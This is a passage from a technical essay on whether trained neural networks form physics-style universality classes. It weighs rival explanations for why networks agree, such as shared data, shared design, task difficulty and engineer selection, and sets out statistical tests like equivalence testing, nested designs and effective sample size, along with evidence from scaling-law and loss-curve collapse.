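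The result is also too strong to describe ordinary networks. It implies that the first layer of one network matches the last layer of another, whereas in a trained image classifier the classes become easier to separate from layer to layer. A nonlinear version would have to explain why corresponding layers agree while early and late layers differ. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* leaves the extension to nonlinear networks for later work. Ziyin and Chuang report that shared representations and progressive sharpening have the same cause in their model, so an extension might also help explain why sharpness rises.

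### Which derivations answer the class question

| Derivation | Details that drop out | Details that still matter | Does it answer the class question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness ceiling (Damian and colleagues) | Architecture and data | Optimizer, batch size | Yes, for full-batch training |
| Neural collapse | Architecture, seed, content of the inputs | Loss, weight decay, class sizes | Yes, for the last layer of a flexible classifier |
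| Two-point theory (van Rossem and Saxe) | Architecture, apart from two learning speeds | Flexibility, size of the initial weights | It proposes an answer but assumes the main step |
| RG with power-law data (Peraza Coppola and colleagues) | Weak interactions, given enough data | Exponents of the kernel and the target | Only for models close to a Gaussian process |
| Linear representations (Ziyin and Chuang) | Seed, width, depth, view of the data | Kind of label noise, weight decay | Only for linear networks |

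The edge of stability is the clearest example of the difference between solving one model and explaining a class. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$, and they analyzed its behavior rigorously. Their result alone leaves open whether real networks stop at the same value for the same reason. Damian and colleagues provide much of the connection to real networks, because their equations apply to any smooth loss with a rising sharpness and a single unstable direction. No similar result yet connects the proofs that sharpness rises to real networks, so each proof explains only its own model.

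Peraza Coppola and colleagues come closest to the physicists' method, but Franklin would call their answer abstract. Many descriptions converge under coarse-graining, and nobody has shown which of these descriptions, if any, fits a particular transformer. Ziyin and Chuang's result is more concrete because anyone can build the networks it covers, although few people would want to use them.

The two derivations that apply to ordinary networks concern behaviors that the training procedure largely determines. The learning rate sets the upper limit on sharpness, and the loss and weight decay set the geometry of neural collapse. The derivations can therefore leave out the details of both the data and the architecture. Scaling exponents and learned features depend on the data, so explaining why different networks share them requires a harder result, which must show that the architecture is irrelevant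 while still accounting for the data.

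## Other reasons why trained networks might agree

Trained networks may agree for ordinary reasons. They may have learned from the same data, just as an alcohol thermometer and an electronic one on the same wall show the same temperature because they measure the same air. The networks may also share parts of their design. Several such reasons can apply at once, and some are compatible with the networks forming a universality class. An experimenter can separate the reasons by changing one ingredient of training at a time and checking whether the networks still agree.

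### Learning from the same data

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. A model encodes each number as a list of values, called its embedding, and they looked for patterns in the embeddings that repeat as the numbers increase. They found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from recent transformers to older word-embedding methods.

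The shared frequencies of numbers in the training text are enough to explain these periodic patterns, so the agreement between networks is weaker evidence of universality than it looks. The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the text, with no network involved. Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to the original frequencies. The periodic patterns hardly changed, even though the numbers no longer had anything to do with the words around them.

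The results differed on a more demanding test, in which the researchers checked whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed near zero, although it had trained on the same text and had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer. The transformer's score fell to 29 when the researchers moved whole sequences of numbers from one passage to another, and to chance with the random numbers. The last-digit pattern therefore depends on which words accompany which numbers, and on whether the network can use that information.

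A common cause explains agreement only if the systems respond to it in the same way. The thermometers wouldn't agree if one were broken. When networks only reproduce a statistic of the text, as with the periods, a universality explanation adds little. For the last digit, the text explains where the pattern comes from, but not why two very different architectures learned it and a third didn't.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived one such response from the data. Language models arrange the twelve months in a circle. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the interval between them, so January is to March as June is to August. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec approximately learn the main eigenvectors of a matrix of these co-occurrences, adjusted for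 how common each word is. For the months, each row of the matrix is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, the slowest waves dominate, and they give month $j$ the coordinates

$$\big(\cos(2\pi j/12),\ \sin(2\pi j/12)\big),$$

up to an overall factor. These twelve points lie on a circle. The rate of the falloff affects only the sizes of the waves. If it takes about three months, the first pair of waves has roughly three times the variance of the next. The proof covers word-embedding methods, but its predictions also match the geometry inside large language models.

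Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle remained. The time of year affects many other words, and those words carry enough of the seasonal pattern to reproduce the circle. An experimenter who deleted only the sentences with two months and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the statistics of the text did not cause the circle.

Training networks on separate datasets doesn't remove a common cause. Two collections of text with no sentence in common still follow Zipf's law, and two sets of photographs usually share a power-law spectrum. To remove this cause, the experimenter has to change those statistics. The test set is also a shared influence, because a representation depends on the inputs as well as on the model, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

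### Shared problems and shared ancestry

Fu and colleagues compare their results to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately under similar pressures. Biologists call this convergent evolution and distinguish it from similarity that species inherit from a common ancestor. The two can occur together, as in humans and octopuses, which evolved camera-like eyes independently but build them with versions of a gene, *Pax6*, that their common ancestor already had.

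Trained networks might also agree because their designs have a common origin, much as the two kinds of eye share *Pax6*. Engineers build most current language models from much the same blocks and train them with a handful of optimizers and similar tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In the last-digit experiment, the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and a third design, Mamba-2, all learned the pattern. The LSTM could learn it too once Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The other three designs already had these connections, so someone who tested only those three might have wrongly concluded that architecture didn't matter.

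*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that trained models' representations agree more within architectural families than between them. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), family predicted agreement better than the source of the data or the organization that trained the model. However, models from one family often also share data and objectives, as the second paper acknowledges, so neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture.

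Biologists distinguish convergence from shared ancestry by asking whether the common ancestor already had the trait. The nearest equivalent for networks is to compare them before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this with language models and found a similarity score of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score between trained models is therefore weak evidence that learning made them similar. The trained models might still share features that the untrained ones lack, because a single score doesn't show which features two networks share.

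Replacing the part that the networks share is a better test. If they then stop agreeing, they may still form a universality class, with that part as one of its defining features, just as a magnet's dimension helps define its universality class. Shared design explains the agreement in place of universality only when the networks must have so many parts in common to agree that they hardly differ.

### Few solutions to a hard task

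In 2021 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. They called this the contravariance principle. For example, a network can tell circles from squares in many ways, but there are far fewer ways to recognize a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. Cao and Yamins used the principle to explain why image classifiers resemble the brain's visual system.

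The first half of the principle is nearly a truism, because if everything that solves task A also solves task B, A can't have more solutions than B. But fewer solutions aren't necessarily more alike. Suppose a network has a single weight, and any value from −2 to 2 solves B, but only −2 and 2 solve A. If training picks among the solutions at random, the average distance between two trained weights is 1.33 for B, the easier task, and 2 for A, the harder one.

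Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, supply conditions under which the second half holds. They distinguish two ways in which a layer of one network can match a layer of another. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one set of activities into the other. In strong alignment, individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned at two neighboring layers. A ReLU unit puts a kink in the network's response at the point where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can neither remove that kink nor move it. The units that cause kinks in one network must therefore have counterparts in the other, which gives

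$$\text{fraction of units matched} \ \ge\ \frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of such units with which any network of that design could do the task to the required accuracy. Yamins and Nayebi use $m$ as their measure of difficulty. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 600 of them, at least 60 percent must match.

A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer and works backward one layer at a time. It requires minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units in any layer, and it has rare exceptions. Nobody knows whether training tends to produce those exceptions. The version for imperfect agreement also gives weaker guarantees for deeper networks. If the mismatch can double at each step backward, its square can grow by a factor of about a million in ten steps, and the theorem then guarantees nothing unless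 the last layers agree almost perfectly.

Yamins and Nayebi think that real networks use a large share of their units, partly because larger models keep improving, but they leave measuring this to future work. They cite an experiment by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made recurrent networks' dynamics more similar across seeds but their weights more different. This fits a universality explanation too, since the weights could vary without affecting the dynamics. In a strictly minimal network, by contrast, the units agree because the task leaves them little freedom, and there are few differences whose irrelevance needs explaining.

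Addition tests the role of difficulty directly. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three. Each group in the answer is a sum that starts again from zero after 999, apart from a carried 1. Two different optimizers led to the same periodic structure. With numbers that fit in one token, the structure varied with the optimizer and the seed. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because six-digit addition in base 10 produced clear classes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while six-digit addition in base 16 produced none for any divisor. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that addition in base 10 splits into separate problems for 2 and 5, whereas 16 has no such pair of factors.

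Usama and Chang found that, on 800 reasoning problems, language models had more similar representations for the problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than for those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, but they offered that explanation after seeing the results. The contravariance principle concerns networks that succeed, so similarity among failures doesn't refute it. The similarity does show that networks can have similar representations without having found the same solution.

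### Three causes of a "platonic" representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and suggested three causes:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which is the contravariance principle again. A theorem in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) likewise makes the diversity of tasks the main reason for convergence.
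- **More capacity.** If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Training favors simple solutions, and the bias is supposed to grow stronger with size.

The second cause, capacity, explains agreement only in combination with the third, simplicity. A larger network can express the best representation, but it can also fit the same data in many more ways, so capacity alone could just as easily make networks less alike. Huh and colleagues recognize this and rely on simplicity to narrow the choice.

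Huh and colleagues found that vision models that did well on more tasks also agreed more with each other. But better models also tend to be larger and to have seen more data, so the comparison doesn't separate the three causes. Widening the networks while keeping the data and the task fixed would be more informative, and they would expect the wider networks to agree more. If $m$ stays at 600 while the width grows from 1,000 to 10,000, Yamins and Nayebi's guarantee drops from 60 percent of units to 6 percent. Yamins and Nayebi's theory permits more agreement than that, but wouldn't explain it unless the added units lowered the loss and so raised $m$.

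### Objectives with a single optimum

A representation is identifiable if every network that reaches the lowest possible loss must have it, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. Huh and colleagues prove a result of this kind for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the representation $f$ satisfies

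$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. The constant cancels when we calculate the distance between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$, so any two networks at the optimum place their observations at the same distances from one another. The result extends to images and text if each picture and each description corresponds to exactly one event and leaves nothing out. Real captions leave out a great deal, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed ones brought language and vision models into closer agreement.

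Symmetry can also restrict the optimum. *Symmetry and Universality* describes a proof that networks must learn certain features, called harmonics, if their task requires them to ignore transformations such as shifts or rotations. For shifts, the harmonics are sine and cosine waves, as they were for the months. This may be why the first layers of many image models contain similar striped filters.

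Simon and colleagues list other identifiability theorems for supervised, self-supervised and unsupervised learning, all of which rest on assumptions about how the data arose. These theorems come closer to a universality explanation than the other rivals do, because they prove that the seed and the architecture make no difference once a network reaches the optimum. But practical networks don't reach it. The LSTM had the same data and objective as the transformer and still ended up with a different representation. To cover such cases, a theorem would have to show that networks with nearly the lowest loss have nearly the same representation. Some objectives don't determine a unique representation, which is why deep linear networks need training noise to agree.

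### Selection by engineers

Researchers discard most of the designs they try. Suppose the accuracies of new designs are spread evenly between 60 and 90 percent, and engineers publish only those above 88 percent. The published designs, about one in fifteen, will all have accuracies within two percentage points of each other. This narrow range results from what engineers will accept, so we can infer little from it about how architecture affects accuracy.

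Engineers also adjust designs until they match a known result. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXt by modifying an older convolutional network step by step to resemble a transformer, and it performs as well as comparable transformers. Its performance is good evidence that high accuracy doesn't require attention, but weak evidence that any reasonable architecture would have reached the same level.

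Huh and colleagues mention two other reasons trained networks might agree. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and designs that suit the available computer chips have an advantage, which Sara Hooker has called the hardware lottery.

Selection best explains agreement in the quantities engineers watch, especially accuracy and loss. It explains less well why models arrange the months in a circle, since nobody chose them for that. To test for selection, a researcher could draw designs at random from a list fixed in advance, give each the same amount of tuning, and report the failures along with the successes.

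### What each explanation predicts

Suppose networks A and B agree on some behavior. In the table, the experimenter changes one thing about B and leaves A alone, except in the difficulty column, where the task becomes harder for both.

| Explanation | New data for B | New architecture for B | Harder task for both | New objective for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause in the data | Agreement ends if the relevant statistics change | Survives if B still picks up those statistics | No general effect | Survives if the objective still depends on those statistics |
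| Shared design | Survives | Ends when B loses the shared part | No general effect | Survives |
| Few solutions | Survives if the task is the same | Survives if B still solves the task without much spare capacity | Agreement grows | Ends if B now has a different task |
| Single optimum | Ends if the optimum moves | Survives if B can still reach the optimum | Weakens if training falls short of the optimum | Ends unless both objectives have the same optimum |
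| Selection by engineers | Weakens until engineers retune B | Ends for most designs that nobody selected | Weakens until engineers select again | Weakens until engineers retune B |
| Universality class | Ends only if a relevant feature of the data changes | Survives any change within the class | No general effect | Ends only if the change is relevant |

The first and last rows are hard to tell apart, because a universality explanation can treat a statistic of the data as a relevant feature. They differ mainly in what they imply about untried architectures. A common cause in the text gave no reason to expect that the LSTM would fail the last-digit test or that adding residual connections would fix the failure. A theory of a universality class would have to predict both results, by giving a condition that an architecture must meet and showing that any other differences fade as networks grow.

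## What it takes to show that a detail is irrelevant

Batterman requires an explanation of universality to account for why a behavior is stable and why it depends on a few features. Both requirements concern what would happen if something changed, so a list of networks that happen to behave alike can't meet either one.

To test the claim that scaling exponents are universal, we need to know how closely the exponents must agree, which networks the claim covers, which details supposedly don't matter and which features do. For example, we might claim that any two networks trained on the same text have exponents within 0.01 of each other, whatever their architectures and seeds, as long as both have residual connections and between ten million and a billion weights. We might also claim that their exponents depend only on the statistics of the text.

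| Test | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Vary the supposedly irrelevant detail alone, over a wide range, and put a bound on its effect | The experiment is too small to detect an effect, or something else changes as well |
| Vary a supposedly relevant feature and check that the behavior changes as predicted | The measurement responds to nothing |
| Name in advance a system that should fall outside the class | Researchers redraw the class after each exception |
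| Use a minimal model to predict a number for a new member | Researchers adjust the model to fit results they already know |
| Sample networks that are independent of one another | The networks agree because they share data, code or design |

### Putting a bound on an effect

Suppose an experimenter trains a transformer and a convolutional network on the same text, with five seeds each. Their average exponents are 0.300 and 0.306, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.010. These data are compatible with a difference of 0.018, nearly twice the tolerance, so they don't show that architecture has no effect on the exponent, even though a significance test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.37). According to Oxford's physiology department (DPAG), about half of research papers and conference presentations misread a nonsignificant result as showing no effect.

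*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual remedy. The experimenter chooses bounds in advance, here −0.01 and 0.01, and assumes at the start that the true difference lies outside them. The experimenter then runs two tests, one to rule out differences of −0.01 or lower and the other to rule out differences of 0.01 or higher. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, the experimenter can treat the architectures as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the bounds. The table shows what the experimenter would conclude from the same averages and standard deviation with more runs.

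| Runs of each architecture | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.006 to 0.018 | Undecided |
| 20 | 0.001 to 0.011 | Undecided |
| 50 | 0.003 to 0.009 | Equivalent, but not identical |

With fifty runs of each architecture, the experimenter can detect an effect of architecture and also show that it is smaller than the tolerance. Even if the true difference is zero, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence requires about 18 runs of each architecture when the tolerance equals the standard deviation between seeds, and about 70 when the tolerance is half as large.

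Where theory gives no tolerance for universality, the distance to the next class is a better guide than Lakens's suggestion, the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. Under Lakens's rule, a researcher with less computing power would get a looser standard. The exponents of ordinary fluids and superfluid helium differ by only about 0.023, so physicists who tolerated differences of 0.03 would have put them in one class. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) instead proposes that researchers report the margin that their data can support. The method's guarantee holds even if someone chooses among several margins after seeing the results.

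The experimenter also has to isolate the effect of the architecture, which usually means retuning the learning rate for each design. If architecture is irrelevant in the physicists' sense, its effect should also shrink as networks grow. A difference that stays at 0.006 from ten million weights to a billion would fail this test, even though it is small.

### How many seeds are enough

Some claims concern every run rather than an average, such as the claim that a certain circuit forms whatever the seed. If a fraction $p$ of all runs are exceptions, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest exception rate still allowed at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

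$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without an exception | Exception rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. They looked for runs whose accuracy on some task was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. They found only two, both at the largest size, and in both the loss had spiked during training. Someone who had trained just five of those ten seeds would have had a 22 percent chance of missing both.

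The overall rate of two in fifty could be misleading if large models are less stable than small ones. But two outliers placed at random would land in the same size group about 18 percent of the time, so these runs are only weak evidence that stability depends on size.

Averages can hide exceptions completely. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion weights, randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further with 80 different seeds. When a tenth of the new training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, the runs split into two clusters, neither of which is described by the overall average. Runs in one cluster scored close to zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, while runs in the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.

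If a fifth of all runs fail, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time. An architecture that always scores 50 percent also has the same average accuracy as one that scores 0 or 100 with equal probability. When some runs succeed and others fail, an experimenter should compare how often each architecture succeeds as well as its average accuracy.

What the seed controls also matters. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates the initial weights, the order of the data and the random alterations to training images. In long training runs, varying any one of these produced as much variation as varying all three. In short runs, varying only the initial weights produced less, so an experiment that varied only those would underestimate the effect of the seed.

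### Separating seeds from architectures

Running more seeds doesn't make up for testing too few architectures. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes an experiment in which researchers examine 100 brain cells from one treated rat and 100 from one untreated rat. It would be wrong to analyze these as 200 independent observations, because any two rats differ somewhat even without treatment. Similarly, 100 runs of a transformer and 100 of a convolutional network give precise information about those two architectures but very little about architectures in general.

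A nested design uses several architectures with several seeds for each. We can write the exponent of run $s$ of architecture $a$ as

$$y_{as} = \mu + A_a + S_{as},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $A_a$ is the effect of the architecture, with variance $\sigma_A^2$, and $S_{as}$ is the effect of the seed, with variance $\sigma_S^2$. If each architecture has $n$ seeds, the expected variance of the architectures' averages is

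$$\sigma_A^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{n}.$$

Suppose an experiment uses eight architectures with five seeds each, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.010. Seeds alone would give the eight averages a standard deviation of about 0.0045. If the averages' observed standard deviation is 0.011, the architectures contribute $\sqrt{0.011^2 - 0.0045^2}$, or about 0.010, as much as the seeds. With only one run of each architecture, the two contributions could not be separated.

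The number of architectures limits how well we can estimate $\sigma_A$. Even with unlimited seeds, a sample of five architectures leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, that the true standard deviation is 2.4 times the observed one. With twenty architectures, the factor falls to 1.4. (Both figures assume that the effects follow a Gaussian distribution.)

*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) used a design that needed less computation. It trained 500 different convolutional networks once each, then retrained two of them repeatedly to measure the effect of randomness. The middle half of the 500 had error scores between 11.5 and 15.5, and in this sample changing the architecture affected error much more than retraining did. Published networks may differ less in accuracy partly because engineers have discarded the worse designs.

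Researchers can treat test cases in the same way. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network that has memory with one that doesn't, using many maps of a small simulated world. With $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ repeated evaluations, the variance of an architecture's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{map}}^2}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}^2}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{n_s n_m n_r}.$$

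The third term arises because one seed may do better than another on certain maps. Repeating the evaluation reduces only the last term, so it can't compensate for having few seeds. *DECoVaC* (2019) adds the optimizer and its settings as further levels.

### Changing the features that should matter

A measure that gave every network the same score would pass any equivalence test. An experimenter therefore also has to change something that should matter and check that the behavior changes by the predicted amount. If a theory predicts that new training data will double an exponent from 0.3 to 0.6, and the exponent rises only to 0.4, the data matter but the theory is wrong about how much.

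The theory should also predict which systems fall outside the class. Rice lists four conditions for the KPZ class of growing edges. Growth at each point depends only on neighboring points, large valleys fill in quickly, the growth rate depends nonlinearly on the slope, and the noise changes quickly and rarely takes extreme values. A colony whose growth depends on fixed irregularities in its surroundings violates the last condition, so we can predict before measuring it that it won't have KPZ exponents.

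Researchers have usually found such boundaries for neural networks only after running the experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers and then tested them on longer ones. Single-layer networks, however wide, did perfectly on the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer numbers. With eight attention heads in each layer, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. A theory that had predicted this minimum depth in advance would have passed a real test. If researchers instead wait for the results and then exclude every network that disagrees, the claim that all members of the class agree becomes true by definition.

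### Predicting a number

A minimal model is most convincing when it predicts a number for a system that was not used to build it. Suppose exponents for untried architectures could plausibly fall between 0 and 0.5, and a toy network predicts one of them to within 0.01. A random guess would be this close about 4 percent of the time. Two such predictions for unrelated architectures would both succeed by luck about once in 625 attempts.

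In physics, the same two scaling dimensions that determine β also determine the other standard critical exponents. Once physicists have put a fluid in the Ising class because of its β, they can predict how its heat capacity grows near the critical point without any further adjustment:

$$C \propto |t|^{-(2 - d/y_t)} = |t|^{-0.110}.$$

A fluid that matched the Ising value of β but not this one would not belong in the class.

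### Galton's problem

All of these tests are weaker if the networks are copies of one another. Anthropologists know this difficulty as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that societies may share a custom because they inherited or borrowed it from a common source. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, explain that such customs are duplicates of one original, not independent results of the same cause. Darwin had recognized a similar difficulty in comparing related species.

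Neighboring cases, like related ones, may not be independent. *Neighbours and relatives* gives an example: countries with more IKEA stores also tend to have more Nobel prizes. Both are concentrated in northern Europe, so counting each Nordic country as a separate case makes the connection look stronger than it is.

In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other but neighboring nations were alike. When neighbors were strongly similar, ordinary regression gave false positives up to 77 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent. Controlling for latitude still left the rate above 50 percent. They also reanalyzed twelve published correlations, allowing for geography and shared ancestry, and found that half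 were compatible with no relationship.

For networks, a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If every pair in a sample of $n$ has correlation $\rho$, the sample is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With $\rho = 0.5$, twenty networks are worth 1.9, and no number of networks is worth more than two. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, but a related calculation showed that their votes carried only as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones.

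These figures don't apply directly to universality claims. Models can be right and wrong together because some questions are harder than others, and if networks form a universality class, that will also make them highly correlated. It would be circular to dismiss their agreement because they are correlated. We have to judge whether networks are related from other evidence, such as records of their data, code and starting weights.

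Those records are often incomplete. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers to each question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Models from the same company agreed more than others did. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed, which could reflect universality or shared training data.

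Taking one network from each family helps, but may not be enough to make the networks independent. Anthropologists compiled a standard sample of 186 societies that leaves out closely related ones, yet Bromham and colleagues report that about half of its variables still show signs of shared ancestry or location. Biologists can also compare pairs of species in which each member is more closely related to its partner than to any other species in the study. An experimenter could likewise train two versions of a network in each of ten families, one with the detail in question and one without it. Whatever the two versions share can't account for the difference between them, and the ten families provide ten comparisons instead of twenty supposedly independent networks.

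### Is this standard too high?

Physicists have passed most of these tests. Xenon and carbon dioxide are different substances, and thin films have different critical exponents from thick blocks, as the theory requires. Franklin also notes that theorists have calculated these exponents by computer simulation and from field theory, and that the results closely match the measured values.

Deep learning is a much younger field than physics, and nobody will train a leading language model 59 times to look for exceptions. Physicists didn't have complete evidence either when Kadanoff proposed the universality hypothesis. Measurements were much rougher then than they are now, and the derivations for most real substances are still incomplete.

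This is a good reason to let researchers propose universality classes on limited evidence, but not to treat those proposals as established. In the bacterial study that Rice describes, the researchers gave up their first model when it got one exponent wrong, which shows that a new application can meet much of the standard. Small networks also take little enough compute to test thoroughly, and Zhao and colleagues trained some of theirs with hundreds of seeds.

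The objection is strongest for the largest models, because results from small networks carry over to them only if a theory or a measured trend shows how a detail's effect changes with size. Without that evidence, researchers can still make a weaker claim. For example, if a developer trains a large model five times and sees the same behavior each time, it can say with 95 percent confidence that more than half of all such runs would show that behavior.

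## Evidence from loss curves and scaling exponents

The closest thing a network has to a critical exponent is the power with which its loss falls as it grows or trains on more data. For language models, researchers usually fit both effects at once:

$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}},$$

where $N$ is again the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, or floor, which no amount of scaling removes. Text has a floor above zero because nobody can predict every next word. To say that two families of networks share an exponent is to say that $\alpha_N$ or $\alpha_D$ is the same for both, while $A$, $B$ and the floor can differ.

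The loss floor plays the same role as the critical temperature of a fluid, but it is harder to determine. An experimenter can find the critical temperature by watching the boundary between liquid and vapor disappear. The floor has to be estimated in the same fit as the exponents, because nobody can train an infinitely large network.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models follows power laws over many orders of magnitude, and that a model's shape has little effect on it. Their formula set no lower limit above zero on the loss. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures and found that they scaled differently, so the best design at one size was not always the best at another.

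### Loss curves that collapse

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared whole training runs instead of final losses. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights to predict the pixels of small images or the moves in chess games, and fully connected networks to learn an artificial function. Within each task they varied mainly the width. Each network trained for $t^*(N)$ tokens, their estimate of the length that makes the best use of computing power at that size. They then rescaled every loss curve:

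$$\ell(x, N) = \frac{L(x\,t^*(N),\, N) - L_\infty}{L(t^*(N),\, N) - L_\infty},$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed. Every curve must end at 1, but nothing forces the curves to agree before that. Within each task, they nearly coincided at all sizes.

The learning-rate schedule affected both the shape of the shared curve and how closely the networks followed it. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves varied about as much as a single network's loss varies between seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero, they varied less than that for up to the last half of training, an effect Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse. This is partly because dividing by a run's own final loss cancels much of the random variation that affects the whole run. Dividing by the average final loss over many seeds would have left a spread as large as the seed noise.

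Poor scaling choices broke the collapse. When the fully connected networks used the same learning rate at every width instead of μP, their loss curves separated, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. The chess models' curves also separated when training length grew as $N^{1.2}$ instead of the optimal $N^{1.02}$. On the image task, subtracting the wrong loss floor also separated the curves.

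Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found a similar collapse in language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion weights, spanning a thousandfold range in training compute. The curves collapsed only when the models shared the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per weight, and optimizer timescale, which is the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. Meta's Llama-2 models differ from one another in tokens per weight and optimizer timescale, and their curves don't collapse. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a new family of models, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the raw loss did.

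They got the best agreement without subtracting any floor, whereas Qiu and colleagues needed to subtract one. Leaving the floor in also makes the test more lenient. Suppose the floor is 2.0 and two models finish at a loss of 2.30, but halfway through training one is at 2.60 and the other at 2.66. With the floor subtracted, their rescaled losses are 2.0 and 2.2, which differ by 10 percent. Without the subtraction, they are 1.13 and 1.16, which differ by about 2 percent.

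### Fixed exponents or exponents set by the data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models form a universality class with fixed exponents. Their formula is

$$L - L_\infty = C_1\,\tau^{-1/3} + C_2\,w^{-1} + C_3\,h^{-1},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of training steps weighted by the learning rate, $w$ is the width and $h$ is the number of layers. They trace the 1/3 to the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, which makes learning slow down when one token deserves nearly all the probability. The width term comes from packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, and the depth term from layers averaging out one another's errors. At the best shape, width and depth both grow as $N^{1/3}$, so $\alpha_N$ is also 1/3. Data and architecture are supposed to affect mainly the coefficients $C_1$, $C_2$ and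 $C_3$.

This formula fits three families of language models well: Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. But Liu and Gore fixed the exponents before fitting and left out some points from models that were too small or had trained too little. The fits therefore show that these exponents are compatible with the data, but don't rule out other exponents. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, the fitted values were between 0.31 and 0.37. This is a better test, but the Pythia models all share their data, basic design and optimizer.

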